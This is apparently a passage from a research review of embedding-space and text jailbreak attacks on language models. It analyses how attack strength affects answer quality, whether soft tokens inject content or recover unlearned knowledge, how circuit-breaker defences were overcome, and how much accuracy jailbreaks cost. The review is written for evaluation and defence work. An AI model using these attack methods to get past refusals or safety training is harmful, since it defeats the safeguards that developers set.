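A score of 0.66 does not mean that the model knows two-thirds of the answers, since some of its correct choices will be lucky. If a model either knows an answer or guesses blindly among four options, the share it knows is

$$k = \frac{a - 0.25}{0.75}$$

where $a$ is its accuracy. By this formula, the original model knew 60% of the answers. The RR model knew about 1% before the attacks and 55% after the best one. The formula is rough, because a model with partial knowledge can rule out some of the options and guess among the rest.

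A model that knows the answer to a multiple-choice question only has to recognise it. The question already contains the relevant points and the correct statement, so the model needs to produce only a single letter. Writing an answer unaided is a different task. A model might correctly choose yeast from a list of things that make bread rise, and still write a recipe with the steps out of order, no quantities and no baking time. In terms of the five levels of success, multiple-choice accuracy measures a narrow kind of correctness, but not usability or even coherence.

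Che and colleagues report that GradDiff models often struggled with basic fluency. The one in the table scored 0.13 for writing, where the lowest possible score is 0.1, yet it answered 67% of the biology questions correctly after the best attack. The attack may have repaired its writing as well, but the team measured writing only before the attacks. This gap matters for embedding-space attacks because the known failures of attacked models, such as looping and drifting off the subject, develop over a long answer, so a test that ends after one letter can't detect them.

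Che and colleagues provide some evidence on whether WMDP-Bio scores carry over to other tests of biological knowledge. They ran the 65 models on a different evaluation of hazardous biology skills, also from the AI Security Institute. Scores on the two tests had a correlation of 0.64, so differences in WMDP-Bio accuracy account for about 41% of the variation in the other test. The link is fairly loose for models that all descend from the same original and differ mainly in how they were made to forget. After controlling for WMDP-Bio accuracy, the team found that the success of most tampering attacks, including the embedding-space attack, was only weakly related to scores on the second test. They conclude that tampering attacks can give warning of a model's vulnerability to new attacks, but not necessarily of what it can do on new tasks.

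## Does a stronger attack give worse answers?

A stronger attack often gives worse answers once it is strong enough to get past the refusal. A very weak attack leaves the model refusing, so adding strength improves the output at first. In most experiments, increasing the strength beyond that point comes with more repetition, more changes of subject or fewer correct answers, although the effect is small in some experiments and absent in one. "Strength" can mean several things, and researchers have seldom varied one while holding the others fixed.

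### Four meanings of strength

An attack can be stronger because it moves the input vectors further, uses more soft tokens, runs for more optimisation steps, or reaches a lower loss on the target. Researchers usually measure how far the vectors have moved, called the size of the perturbation, by the Euclidean length of the change.

These quantities depend on each other. At every step, Schwinn and colleagues move each number in the soft tokens up or down by the same small amount $\alpha$, using only the sign of the gradient. After $T$ steps on $n$ soft tokens of $d$ numbers each, the size of the perturbation is therefore at most

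$$\lVert a_T - a_0 \rVert_2 \;\le\; \alpha\, T \sqrt{nd}$$

where $a_0$ is the starting point and $a_T$ the result. More steps and more soft tokens both leave room for a larger perturbation. The loss behaves differently, because it can't fall below zero. Once the model gives the target a probability of 99%, the loss is about 0.01 and has almost nowhere to go, but the numbers still move by the full $\alpha$ at each step. The perturbation can keep growing with almost nothing left to gain.

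### Overfitting to the target

Overfitting means matching the training examples so closely that the result works badly on anything else. Here the training example is the target, an agreeing opening, and the loss ignores the rest of the response. Some soft tokens might produce that opening by making the model generally willing to answer. Others might just make the opening so likely that the model keeps repeating it.

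The attack can also adjust many numbers to produce one short sentence. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, each embedding has 4,096 numbers, so 20 soft tokens have 81,920. The individual attacks by Schwinn and colleagues needed nine steps on average to elicit an agreeing response, but their standard runs on harmful requests lasted 200 steps. Most of the steps in such a run raise the probability of an opening that the model already writes.

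Besides overfitting, an attack might worsen the output by using vectors far from any real token's embedding. The model wasn't trained on such vectors, so they might disrupt it whatever the target is. If so, a large perturbation should damage the output even when it isn't fitted to a target.

### More soft tokens

Schwinn and colleagues ran their Harry Potter test with 1, 5 and 20 soft tokens. The test scores an unlearned model on facts from the books. The table shows how many questions the model answered correctly at least once.

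| Attack | 1 soft token | 5 soft tokens | 20 soft tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual (55 questions) | 14 | 12 | 11 |
| Universal (55 questions) | 17 | 17 | 14 |
| Universal, fitted to a quarter of the questions and tested on the other 42 | 12 | 7 | 7 |
| Universal, fitted to half of the questions and tested on the other 28 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

For individual attacks, the success rate falls from 25.5% to 21.8% and then 20%, a difference of three questions, which could easily be chance. The direction is the same in all four rows, but they aren't independent confirmations because they share a model and many of the same questions. The steepest fall, from 10 correct answers to 4 and then 3, is on the 42 unseen questions when only the model's ordinary output counts, without text decoded from its intermediate layers.

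Schwinn and colleagues read these results as a sign of overfitting. In their view, using fewer soft tokens acts as regularisation, a restriction that keeps the optimisation from fitting its examples too closely. A universal attack is restricted in a similar way, because one set of soft tokens has to work for every question, and it beat the individual attack at all three lengths.

One result fits this account poorly. With a single soft token, the attack fitted to half of the questions did worse on unseen ones than the attack fitted to a quarter. Fitting to more examples normally reduces overfitting, so the attack fitted to half should have done better. Schwinn and colleagues mention the same pattern for harmful requests. The gap may be noise, since the test sets are small and contain different questions, but it makes the explanation less certain than the table alone suggests.

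The TOFU experiment, on facts about invented authors, shows no such decline. Going from 1 to 20 soft tokens raised the individual attack's word-overlap score by 0.02 with both unlearning methods. On unseen questions, the universal attack's score fell by 0.01 to 0.03. These changes are tiny, and a wrong name or date barely affects the score, so the experiment could have missed a real loss of accuracy. It is equally possible that the Harry Potter trend doesn't hold for other material.

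### More optimisation steps

*Continuous Embedding Attacks via Clipped Inputs in Jailbreaking Large Language Models* reports the clearest decline. In its attack, the optimised vectors make up the whole input, and only the target determines the subject. The researchers ran their automatic check for refusal and repetition on a Llama model's output after 100, 500 and 1,000 steps. The table gives the pass rates for inputs that started as random vectors.

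| Length of input | 100 steps | 500 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 vector | 68% | 90% | 88% |
| 40 vectors | 78% | 68% | 60% |
| 100 vectors | 72% | 38% | 18% |

More steps helped when the attack used a single vector, but with 100 vectors, three quarters of the early successes had been lost by step 1,000. Inputs that started as real tokens showed a similar pattern. This would be expected from overfitting, since a long input gives the optimisation much more freedom than it needs, and extra steps let it use that freedom.

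The researchers attribute the decline to repetition but don't give separate counts for repetition and refusal. They report similar behaviour in a second model, Vicuna, without giving the figures.

Limiting how far the vectors could stray from the average embedding of real tokens helped some inputs and hurt others. For inputs that started as a mixture of real tokens and random vectors, the limit raised the pass rate after 1,000 steps from 62% to as much as 83% at length 40, and from 30% to 60% at length 100. For a single vector, the tightest limit cut the pass rate from 88% to 8%, presumably because the vector no longer had enough room to produce the target. The attack therefore needs some room to move the vectors, but long inputs have too much without a limit. Because the limit would reduce both overfitting and distortion, this result can't show which of them lowers the pass rate on long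 inputs.

The decline is visible only because each of these pass rates covers a single point in the run. The 100% result on harmful requests is a cumulative success rate, which can't fall during a run. A request that succeeded at step 100 still counts as a success at step 1,000, even if by then the model only repeats one word.

### Larger perturbations

Schwinn and colleagues also compared the size of the perturbation with the quality of the output on the Harry Potter questions. Larger perturbations were associated with higher perplexity, meaning the text was less predictable to a language model, and with fewer correct answers. The researchers take this as further evidence of overfitting.

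This comparison only shows a correlation. The perturbation's size was not set in advance and tends to grow during a run, so the largest perturbations probably come from late steps. We can't tell from the chart whether the damage came from the size or from the extra steps. The text also stayed predictable. If the plotted values are average losses, as seems likely, the highest one corresponds to a true perplexity of only about 1.8, which is very low.

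*Embedding Poisoning* directly varies the size of the change to the embeddings. In each of ten harmful requests, the researchers added a number to a randomly chosen dimension of every token's embedding. They increased the number in small steps and sorted Llama 2's responses into types. With little or no change, the model refused. With a moderate change, some responses carried out the request, some gave harmful information about a slightly different request, and some only described the subject in general terms. With a large change, the model left the subject or produced unreadable text, such as a loop of punctuation marks. Nine other dimensions gave the same three-stage pattern, but the stages began and ended at different values.

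This experiment involved no target and no optimisation, so overfitting can't explain the bad output at large perturbation sizes. Distortion can explain at least the unreadable text. The off-topic answers are harder to interpret because the perturbation changed the request's own vectors, so the model may have been answering the altered request. Schwinn and colleagues' attack doesn't change those vectors, so it wouldn't change the subject in this way.

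The evidence comes from ten requests and one model, and a perturbation that is large for one model can be negligible for another. When the researchers later searched for successful perturbations in six models, the average size differed by a factor of more than 300 between Llama 3.1 and Gemma.

Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Safety Risks of Large Language Models through Concept Activation Vector*, tried to limit the damage to answers by finding the smallest perturbation that makes the model's internal state on a harmful request resemble its state on a harmless one. Their method changes vectors in the model's inner layers instead of its input, so it isn't strictly an embedding-space attack, but it involves the same trade-off. They compared it with a version in which they set the perturbation's size and layers by hand. The table averages their results over two Llama 2 models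 and two sets of 50 requests.

| Measure | Set by hand | Smallest sufficient change |
|---|---|---|
| No refusal phrase in the response | 97% | 100% |
| Response rated useful | 90% | 95.5% |
| Response with language flaws | 15% | 3.5% |

GPT-4 rated usefulness and language flaws, which cover repetition, vagueness and mixing a refusal with help. A "useful" rating means GPT-4 judged that a person would act on the response immediately, not that the instructions were correct. The two versions score almost the same under the refusal-phrase rule, but one has four times the rate of language flaws. Since the automatic method also chose which layers to change, the size of the change may not explain the whole difference.

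In a separate test, Xu and colleagues varied the perturbation size and compared three attacks, but they report only how often refusal phrases were absent. They warn that this rule counts garbled text as a success when the perturbation is too large, so the test can't show where answer quality begins to fall.

Their published comparison also includes a soft-prompt attack, which works in the embedding space. GPT-4 found language flaws in 44% to 68% of the responses to this attack, compared with 0% to 10% for the smallest-change method. Graders rarely rate the language of such responses separately from their harmfulness, as GPT-4 did here. However, the soft-prompt figure probably includes many refusals, because 20% to 44% of the responses contained a refusal phrase, and a refusal lacks the specific details that the grader looked for. The figure therefore doesn't show how often the soft prompt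 made the text incoherent.

### Lower loss, more toxicity and fewer correct answers

Lower loss was linked to more toxic responses, which seems to be evidence against the idea that stronger attacks give worse answers. However, Schwinn and colleagues used a low threshold for toxicity, counting any response that scored above 0.1 out of 1.

Optimising harder could thus make responses look more harmful while making them less accurate. Early in a run, as the loss falls, the model stops refusing and begins to use the vocabulary of the request, which raises the toxicity score. Later steps may add repetition or errors without lowering that score, since an abusive sentence remains abusive when repeated. Tuning an attack for the lowest loss or the highest toxicity could therefore go past the point where the answers are best.

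This is still a hypothesis, because the toxicity result comes from harmful requests to ordinary Llama 2, while the accuracy result comes from asking an unlearned version questions about a children's book. To test it, someone would have to score the same responses for both tone and correctness at several points in a run, using questions with known answers.

### The circuit-breaker models

Models with circuit breakers are a hard case for the attack because their training is meant to spoil harmful output. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, describe redirecting the model's internal states on harmful text towards states that produce incoherent text or a refusal. If $r$ is the original model's internal state on a piece of harmful text and $r'$ is the retrained model's state on the same text, the training minimises

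$$\max\left(0,\; \frac{r \cdot r'}{\lVert r \rVert\, \lVert r' \rVert}\right)$$

This is zero when the two states are at right angles or point in opposing directions, so none of the old direction remains in the new state. A second term keeps the states on ordinary text close to their original values.

Making a hardened model start its answer by agreeing rarely gets it to comply. Zou and colleagues tested an attack that writes the start of the answer for the model. It succeeded on 84.9% of requests with ordinary Llama 3 but on 3.3% with the hardened version. Hardening also reduced the success rate of their embedding-space attack, from 80.4% to 9.6% on Llama 3 and from 92.1% to 15.7% on Mistral.

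Schwinn and colleagues then attacked the same two hardened models with 2,000 steps, ten times their usual number. Their other attacks generally started from a row of identical punctuation marks, but they noticed that starting from one repeated character often led the model to repeat it in its output. For the hardened models, they instead started from the embeddings of a few ordinary sentences, written by hand to encourage cooperation, and found that the responses were higher quality. They kept the first wording they tried, and the cumulative success rate was 100% on both models.

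Running ten times as many steps therefore didn't stop the attack from producing at least one response per request that the grader accepted. The extra steps may still have made the typical response worse, which a cumulative rate wouldn't show. The change of starting point also suggests that quality depends on where the optimisation begins as well as how long it runs. Soft tokens that start as real sentences may stay closer to inputs the model can process normally. The steps and the start changed together, so separating their effects would require running the same start for 200 and 2,000 steps and comparing complete answers.

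When Zou and colleagues introduced the defence, they called optimising the input vectors "an unrealistically strong threat model". That objection is fair for a model behind a text interface, but weaker for the two hardened models, whose weights anyone can download. It also concerns who could carry out the attack and doesn't address the quality of the answers.

A smaller replication got a much lower success rate. In *Accumulating attacks against circuit breaker*, Nafis ran the original attack and a strengthened one on the hardened Mistral and measured success rates of 18.3% and 52.8%. The strengthened attack used twice as many steps as the original, but only half as many as Schwinn and colleagues used. It also produced 20 responses per request instead of one, so the extra chances may explain part of the increase. Nafis checked some of the grader's decisions by hand and found errors in 3 of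 50 cases (6%) for the original attack and 40 of 250 (16%) for the strengthened one. That difference could be due to chance, and Nafis doesn't report how many of the errors were false successes. If most of them were, the stronger attack's advantage is smaller than the success rates suggest.

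## Does the content come from the model or from the attack?

If an embedding-space attack targets only an agreeing opening, the correct facts that follow almost certainly come from the model. The soft tokens may be supplying the answer if the attack targets the answer itself, because even one soft token can encode a long passage of text. Researchers have used both designs on unlearned models, but only attacks that target the opening give good evidence that a model still contains the information.

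### Forcing a known answer

In *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025), Chen, Szyller and colleagues argue that soft tokens are too powerful to test whether unlearning has worked. They used TOFU, the benchmark about invented authors, to compare models that had never seen the facts about those authors, models fine-tuned on the facts, and fine-tuned models that had then unlearned them by one of seven methods.

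For each question, the target was the complete reference answer. If the optimisation failed, Chen and colleagues doubled the number of soft tokens, up to 16, and tried again. If the test worked, a model without the facts should have needed more soft tokens than a model with them. The table gives the average number needed.

| Model | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Never saw the facts | 3.07 | 3.11 |
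| Fine-tuned on the facts | 2.95 | 3.21 |
| Unlearned the facts (range over seven methods) | 3.06 to 3.40 | 3.11 to 3.33 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, though the measure is coarse and the numbers varied so much between questions that a small difference could have gone unnoticed. But on Llama 3, the model that had never seen the facts needed slightly fewer soft tokens than the model trained on them. With more optimisation steps, one or two soft tokens were enough for every answer.

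Chen and colleagues then replaced the answers with random strings, drawing each character from a set of 94. No model could have memorised these strings, and knowing one character doesn't help predict the next. A single soft token could still force a model to write 150 random characters, and ten could force more than 400. Some attempts needed several restarts. The team didn't have enough computing time to test longer strings, so the true maximum may be higher.

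### How much a soft token can hold

A short calculation shows why this is possible. Choosing one character from 94 takes log₂ 94, or about 6.55 bits of information. The string of 150 characters therefore contains

$$150 \times \log_2 94 \approx 983 \text{ bits}$$

If the computer stores each of the 4,096 numbers in a Llama 2 soft token in 16 bits, the soft token has room for

$$4{,}096 \times 16 = 65{,}536 \text{ bits}$$

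The random string would take up only 1.5% of that room. A short answer needs far less. "Aragog", the name of Hagrid's spider, would need about 28 bits even if each of its six letters were chosen at random from the alphabet.

The figure of 65,536 bits is only an upper limit, because the model also has to be able to turn the numbers back into text. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, measured how much of the room a model can use. They kept the model's weights frozen and optimised one input vector until the model reproduced a chosen text. Their measure, information gain, is the fall in the text's total cross-entropy:

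$$C_H = H_{\text{without the vector}} - H_{\text{with the vector}}$$

On the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the gain was about 4,900 bits for passages from old books, 4,800 for recent fan fiction and 4,500 for random words. These gains are roughly 7% of the theoretical capacity, but still more than four times the information content of Chen and colleagues' 150-character string. The gain was almost the same whether or not the model could have seen the text before. The books were probably in its training data, while the fan fiction appeared online too late to be included.

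The longest texts were 1,568 tokens for natural language and 792 for random words. Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Cramming*, found a weakness in the larger figure. It counts a token as correct if the model predicts it when given the correct text up to that point. When the model had to generate the whole text unaided, it often made a mistake at the first or second token and never recovered, so only about 40% of tokens matched on average. Tarasov and colleagues instead lengthened the text one token at a time and required perfect reproduction at each stage. By this stricter standard, one vector still held 1,438 tokens on average. Mezentsev and Oseledets (2025), in *Exploring the Latent Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation*, used two vectors to generate hundreds of correct tokens in a single pass, rather than one token at a time.

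Storing text in this way damages the model's other abilities. When Tarasov and colleagues placed such a vector before questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, accuracy fell almost to zero and the model stopped giving answers in a readable form. A random vector in the same position did little harm. This suggests that optimising a vector does more damage than simply inserting an unfamiliar one. The result therefore supports overfitting over distortion as the reason strong attacks spoil answers. These vectors are not exactly comparable to attacks, however, because they held whole passages, while an attack that aims to make the model begin by agreeing only has to produce a sentence.

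### Why the target matters

The capacity calculation shows that an answer would fit into a soft token, but the optimisation can only put it there if it has access to the answer. The amount of information an attack can inject about an answer therefore has two limits:

$$\text{injected information} \;\le\; \min\left(\text{capacity of the soft tokens},\; \text{information about the answer in the fitting data}\right)$$

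Here the fitting data are the questions and targets used in the optimisation. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the target is the answer, so both limits are high and injection is easy. When Schwinn and colleagues attacked unlearned models on TOFU, the target was "Sure, the answer is" for every question. That phrase contains no information about any particular author, so the second limit is close to zero however large the soft tokens are. If the model then gives the right name, the name must have come from its weights, unless it was a lucky guess.

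Chen and colleagues' objection therefore doesn't apply directly to Schwinn and colleagues' results, although Chen's group presents it as a general problem with soft-token attacks. They acknowledge that the person running the attack must know the target text. Someone who already knows the text learns nothing from the output, though Chen and colleagues suggest that knowing part of it might be enough to extract the rest. In the preprint, they call these attacks "inadequate" for auditing. In the published abstract, they limit the result to "a strong auditor setting" and say only that auditors must use the attacks carefully.

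Even when the target doesn't contain the answer, the Harry Potter experiment has two small gaps. One is in the scoring, where the researchers used the answer key to check whether any of up to 3,200 output strings per question was right. Picking one string out of 3,200 can add up to log₂ 3,200, or about 11.6 bits, of information. That might be enough to credit the model with a common first name it had guessed, but not with a name as unusual as "Aragog".

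The other gap affects universal attacks, where a name in one question may be part of the answer to another. One question asks for Hermione's surname, and another asks for Harry's two best friends, one of whom is Hermione. Soft tokens fitted to the surname question could in principle carry her name over to the question about friends. This could affect only a few questions, since most answers in the printed examples don't appear in any other printed question.

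### What the held-out questions rule out

Schwinn and colleagues' best evidence that the attack did not inject the answers comes from a universal attack. They fitted it to a quarter of the Harry Potter questions, and it drew out the answers to 12 of the remaining 42 (28.6%). The soft token could not have stored those 12 answers, because the targets contained no answers even for the fitted questions.

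The attack did worse in other settings. That matters more for judging how well the attack works than for deciding where the facts came from, since even a few unusual names would be hard to explain by chance.

Testing on held-out questions does not rule out every kind of injection, however. The soft tokens might carry information that helps with all the questions, such as a pattern in the answers. If most of the breads in a quiz contain yeast, a prompt fitted to some of the questions could make a model answer "yeast" to the others, and the model would score well without having learned any recipes.

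Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, identified this problem before anyone used soft tokens to attack safety training. They optimised input vectors to retrieve facts from language models and found that their method, like earlier ones, exploited regularities in the training facts to predict new ones more accurately. The survey *Give Me the Facts!* (2023) notes that optimised prompts can elicit facts even from models with random weights, which have not learned any.

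TOFU has the same weakness. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a model older than the benchmark, on multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's invented authors. Its accuracy also rose significantly on questions it had not trained on. Feng and colleagues attribute this to patterns that the questions share, though some of the gain may come from practice with the format. Either way, Schwinn and colleagues' held-out TOFU scores are weaker evidence of recall than their Harry Potter result. The Harry Potter targets contained no answers from which to learn a pattern, and a pattern would be unlikely to produce names like "Hogsmeade" or "Fluffy".

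### When the attacker chooses the answer

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) showed how injected content can carry over to new questions. They attacked o1-preview and o1-mini, two reasoning models from 2024 that write out a chain of thought before answering. They gave each model an arithmetic or harder mathematics problem and a marked span of text, with instructions to ignore the span. The attacker controlled only that span and filled it with soft tokens.

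Zaremba and colleagues tested attacks with three goals: to make the model answer "42" to every problem, add 1 to the correct answer, or multiply the correct answer by 7. They first collected the model's ordinary reasoning on a set of training problems. They then optimised the soft tokens to make that reasoning, followed by the attacker's answer, as probable as possible, and tested the tokens on different problems. With no limit on the size of the soft-token vectors, adding more tokens quickly brought the success rate close to 100%. Giving the model more time to reason made the attack less successful in nearly all tasks.

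In one example, the model had to find the smallest positive whole number *b* for which *x*² + *bx* + 2008 factors. It listed the pairs of factors, correctly worked out that the answer was 259, wrote that it should ignore the marked text, and repeated 259, but then gave 42 as its final answer.

The "42" came entirely from the attack, yet it appeared on a problem that the soft tokens had never been fitted to, so a held-out test alone would have missed this kind of injection. A held-out test is informative for Harry Potter because the right answer differs from question to question, and no single stored name could account for 12 right answers.

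The other two goals combine content from both sources. If asked for 74 + 98, a successfully attacked model would answer 173 (172 + 1) or 1,204 (172 × 7) instead of 172. The soft tokens supply the rule for changing the answer, but the model has to do the addition. An attacked model can work out the right answer and still output a wrong one, so errors under attack don't prove that a model lacks the knowledge.

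These experiments also suggest that larger perturbations do not always make the output worse. When the length of the soft tokens was not limited, they grew to more than 1,000 times the length of an ordinary embedding, but the reasoning in the "42" example stayed coherent until the last line. In another example, where the soft tokens were held to normal length, the reasoning was more disturbed. The model repeatedly misread the marked text, though it still solved the problem. The reasoning in the "42" example probably stayed coherent because the optimisation rewarded the full chain of thought, whereas an attack that aims for an agreeing opening rewards nothing after it.

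### Injection through ordinary tokens

Feng and colleagues extend the objection to attacks made of real tokens. They examined Enhanced GCG, which puts the same 100 optimised tokens before every question. With a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, a string of that length can hold roughly 1,500 bits. The attack reached about 55% accuracy on the roughly 1,300 four-choice biology questions in the WMDP benchmark, and they estimate that storing the answers to 55% of those questions takes about 1,430 bits. They conclude that the string could contain enough information to produce the result.

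As with soft tokens, a string that could hold the answers doesn't necessarily contain them. The attackers fitted the string to fewer than ten questions, whose correct letters amount to less than 20 bits. The optimisation also used the original model's internal states for those examples, which could have added some information. But it is hard to see how that information could include the answers to a thousand other questions.

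In one experiment, Feng and colleagues trained a small Llama model on the WMDP biology test until it had overfitted to the answers, then optimised a string against that model using seven of the questions. When they put the string before the questions and gave them to the original model, its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. They interpret this as injected knowledge, but the string may instead have made the model better at choosing letters in a multiple-choice test. Optimising a second string against the original model would help to separate these explanations, since that model had not been trained on the answers.

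Another of their results fits the alternative. When they used Enhanced GCG on an unlearned model, accuracy was 53.9% if they scored the most probable answer letter, but only 26.3% if they scored answers the model wrote out. The attack string may have improved the choice of letter without restoring much knowledge the model could express.

### Evidence of recall from other methods

Several methods that can inject little or no content also find knowledge in unlearned models. Chen and colleagues report that the unlearned Harry Potter model revealed all the supposedly forgotten information when they reworded their questions by hand and used a chat format. To and Le (2025), in *Harry Potter is Still Here!*, probe for the same kind of leakage with indirect prompts. In *The Tokens Remember* (2026), splitting the same input into different tokens recovered the suppressed answer among the top five candidates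 74.5% of the time.

*Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) instead measures how much identifiable information remains in a model's internal states after unlearning. Across different models and unlearning methods, this measure correlated with the success of two attacks, with coefficients of 0.45 to 0.71. If the attacks had supplied the answers themselves, their success should not have depended on what was left in the model. The correlations are far from perfect, so other factors matter too.

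Schwinn and colleagues were therefore right that much of the knowledge had survived in the Harry Potter model. Chen and colleagues' results are consistent with this, but show that forcing a known answer would have appeared to reveal the knowledge even if it had been gone.

### Controls for injected content

Four controls help to separate recall from injection, and each has a gap that another can cover.

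| Control | What it guards against | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A target without the answer | Copying the answer into the soft tokens | Lucky guesses picked out by the answer key |
| Held-out questions | Storing the answers to the test questions | One answer, rule or pattern that works for many questions |
| The same attack on a model that never saw the facts | Mistaking guesses, style or injected content for knowledge | Other differences between the two models |
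| False answers as targets | Assuming that a model must know whatever the attack makes it state | The source of a true answer obtained with an answer-free target |

The test with false answers works best as a comparison with the true answer. An auditor could force the unlearned model to name the spider "Aragog" and then, in a separate run, "Sprinkles". If both took the same effort, getting "Aragog" would be no evidence that the model still knew the name. If "Aragog" were consistently easier, the model would probably have retained some trace of it. The experiments with random strings and the answer "42" show that soft tokens can force arbitrary content, but neither compared the effort needed to force true and false answers to the same question.

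Feng and colleagues recommend that researchers also disclose an "injection budget", an estimate of how much information an attack could add, and keep it within a fixed limit. Whether an embedding-space attack stayed within that limit would depend on how the information was estimated. A single soft token would exceed almost any sensible budget if the estimate were based on the size of the vectors, whereas Schwinn and colleagues' attack would use almost none of the budget if it were based on what the fitting data reveal about the answers.

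Schwinn and colleagues used held-out questions and targets that didn't contain the answers, but they didn't test a model that had never been trained on the facts. Chen and colleagues tested such a model, but with targets that contained the answers. An attack on such a model with answer-free targets would be easy to run on TOFU, using Llama 2 before fine-tuning. If that model's word-overlap score under attack also rose to about 0.5, the increase in the unlearned models would probably reflect style rather than recovered knowledge. If its score stayed well below that, the difference between its score and theirs would be a much better estimate of how much knowledge the attack recovered.

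## How much accuracy do other attacks cost, and does that carry over?

Attacks made of ordinary text can remove nearly all of a model's accuracy or almost none, depending on the attack, the model and the task. In the best-known study, one attack left a model unable to solve most of the school mathematics problems it normally gets right. A 2026 study of newer models found much smaller losses. Neither study tested embedding-space attacks, so any estimate of how much accuracy those remove is an inference. The loss is probably small for a mild attack and short factual questions, but there is little evidence about long reasoning.

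### Measuring the loss

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, got around the difficulty of grading dangerous answers by making models refuse harmless questions. They chose questions with known answers, made a model refuse them, attacked the model, and compared its accuracy with that of the original. They call the fraction of normal accuracy that disappears the jailbreak tax. ("Jailbreak" is the common name for an attack that gets past a model's refusals.)

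The team tested models on 1,000 biology questions from WMDP, 1,000 school math word problems from GSM8K, and competition problems from a harder set called MATH. They used the system prompt, the text an operator places ahead of a conversation, to tell some models not to answer questions on one of these subjects. They fine-tuned other models on examples of refusals. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a closed model from Anthropic, they relied on its existing safety training. To trigger refusals, they had another model reword school problems to mention sensitive subjects while keeping the numbers and logic the same, and Claude refused most of them.

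Rewording alone can make a problem harder, so the team also wrote versions about unicorns and magic potions as a baseline. The largest Llama model they tested solved 95% of the original school problems but only 52% of the fantasy versions.

Write $f$ for the refusing model, $p$ for a question, $y$ for its correct answer and $\mathcal{A}(f,p)$ for the model's output under attack. The symbol $\bot$ stands for a failure to answer. The success rate is the share of questions that the attacked model answers at all:

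$$\text{JailSucc} = \Pr\left[\mathcal{A}(f,p) \neq \bot\right]$$

Utility is the share of those answers that are correct:

$$\text{JailUtil} = \Pr\left[\mathcal{A}(f,p) = y \;\middle|\; \mathcal{A}(f,p) \neq \bot\right]$$

If BaseUtil is the original model's accuracy, the tax is

$$\text{JTax} = \frac{\text{BaseUtil} - \text{JailUtil}}{\text{BaseUtil}}$$

The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 normally solves 93.9% of the school problems. Under an attack with a tax of 91%, its accuracy on the problems it answers is

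$$0.939 \times (1 - 0.91) \approx 0.085$$

or about 8.5%. A grader that checked only for compliance would count every one of those answers as a success, although more than nine in ten are wrong.

Utility leaves out the questions that the model still refuses. If this attack got answers to half of the problems, the user would have correct answers to only about 4% of the full set. The questions the model answers may also be easier or harder than average, which matters most when it answers few. On the biology questions, for example, one attack with a low tax succeeded less than 20% of the time.

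The paper's text and formula define success differently. The text counts only correct answers in the required format, which would make utility 100% by definition, so the team must have used the formula, which counts any answer. The format still matters, because if the team treated an output with no readable final answer as a failure to answer, garbled text would lower the success rate and leave the tax unchanged.

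Taxes on different tests aren't directly comparable either. The same Llama model scores 79.2% on the biology questions, which have four options each. If an attack left it guessing at random, it would still score about 25%, a tax of 68%. On the mathematics problems, where the model has to produce a number, the tax could reach almost 100%.

### Which attacks cost the most

The 91% figure comes from PAIR, an attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request. On the hardest competition problems, the 70-billion-parameter Llama lost more than 80% of its accuracy under PAIR. It lost more than 40% under a related rephrasing attack called TAP, and also under an attack that translates the request.

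Other attacks largely preserved accuracy, including fine-tuning the refusals away and filling the prompt with many examples of answered questions. Cancelling the system prompt's instruction with another instruction caused no measurable loss. The refusal training or instruction therefore can't have destroyed the model's ability, and the losses must come from the attacks. Nikolić and colleagues also tested the refusing models on unrelated subjects. An 8-billion-parameter Llama trained to refuse mathematics scored 84.6% on humanities and social science questions, compared with 83.6% before the training.

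Rephrasing may lower accuracy because the rewriting model garbles the question. To prevent this, the team told the rewriting model in TAP and one version of PAIR to leave the question itself unchanged. TAP still caused one of the largest drops in accuracy on the school problems, so either the rewriting model often did not follow the instruction, or the text it put around the question interfered with the reasoning.

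Attacks with similar success rates often reduced accuracy by very different amounts, and there was no clear link between success rate and accuracy loss. Harder problems did not tend to show larger losses either, and the rephrasing attacks reduced accuracy most on the school problems.

The wrong answers can look convincing. In one problem about a worker's earnings in cargo, the correct answer is 20 kilograms. Under the attack that uses many examples, the model explains its working in detail but splits the shipments wrongly between pay rates and arrives at 7. Even an attack that reduces accuracy only slightly on average can therefore produce a convincing wrong answer.

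Most attacks caused similarly large losses of accuracy on Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, the two rephrasing attacks got answers more than 99% of the time, and the largest loss of accuracy from any attack was 26%.

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, found that attacks tend to lower accuracy. They applied 37 attacks to 171 general knowledge questions from the MMLU test, which GPT-4o would have answered without an attack. The attacks best at overcoming refusals in other tests tended to lower GPT-4o's score the most. The pattern was the same when they gave harmful requests to Dolphin, a model with its safety training removed, although a language model graded those answers and nobody checked them against known solutions.

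That trade-off isn't universal. Nikolić and colleagues point out that AgentHarm, a 2024 benchmark of harmful multi-step tasks, showed little loss of ability, but it tested only one attack.

### Newer models lose less

*Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) reported that attacks using ciphers or less common languages got low scores for answer quality even when the model didn't refuse. It suggested that these attacks could become more dangerous as models got better at those ciphers and languages. This is a reason to expect the loss of accuracy to shrink over time.

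*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, May 2026), from a team at Anthropic, reported a pattern of this kind in tests of 28 attacks on five Claude models. Most of the attacks came from professional testers or from outsiders who had reported them for a reward. The questions came from five multiple-choice science benchmarks, including the WMDP biology set, which mainly tests recall, and GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level set that requires much more reasoning.

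The table shows accuracy on those two benchmarks. The last column shows the average share of accuracy lost across all five benchmarks, calculated from the published scores.

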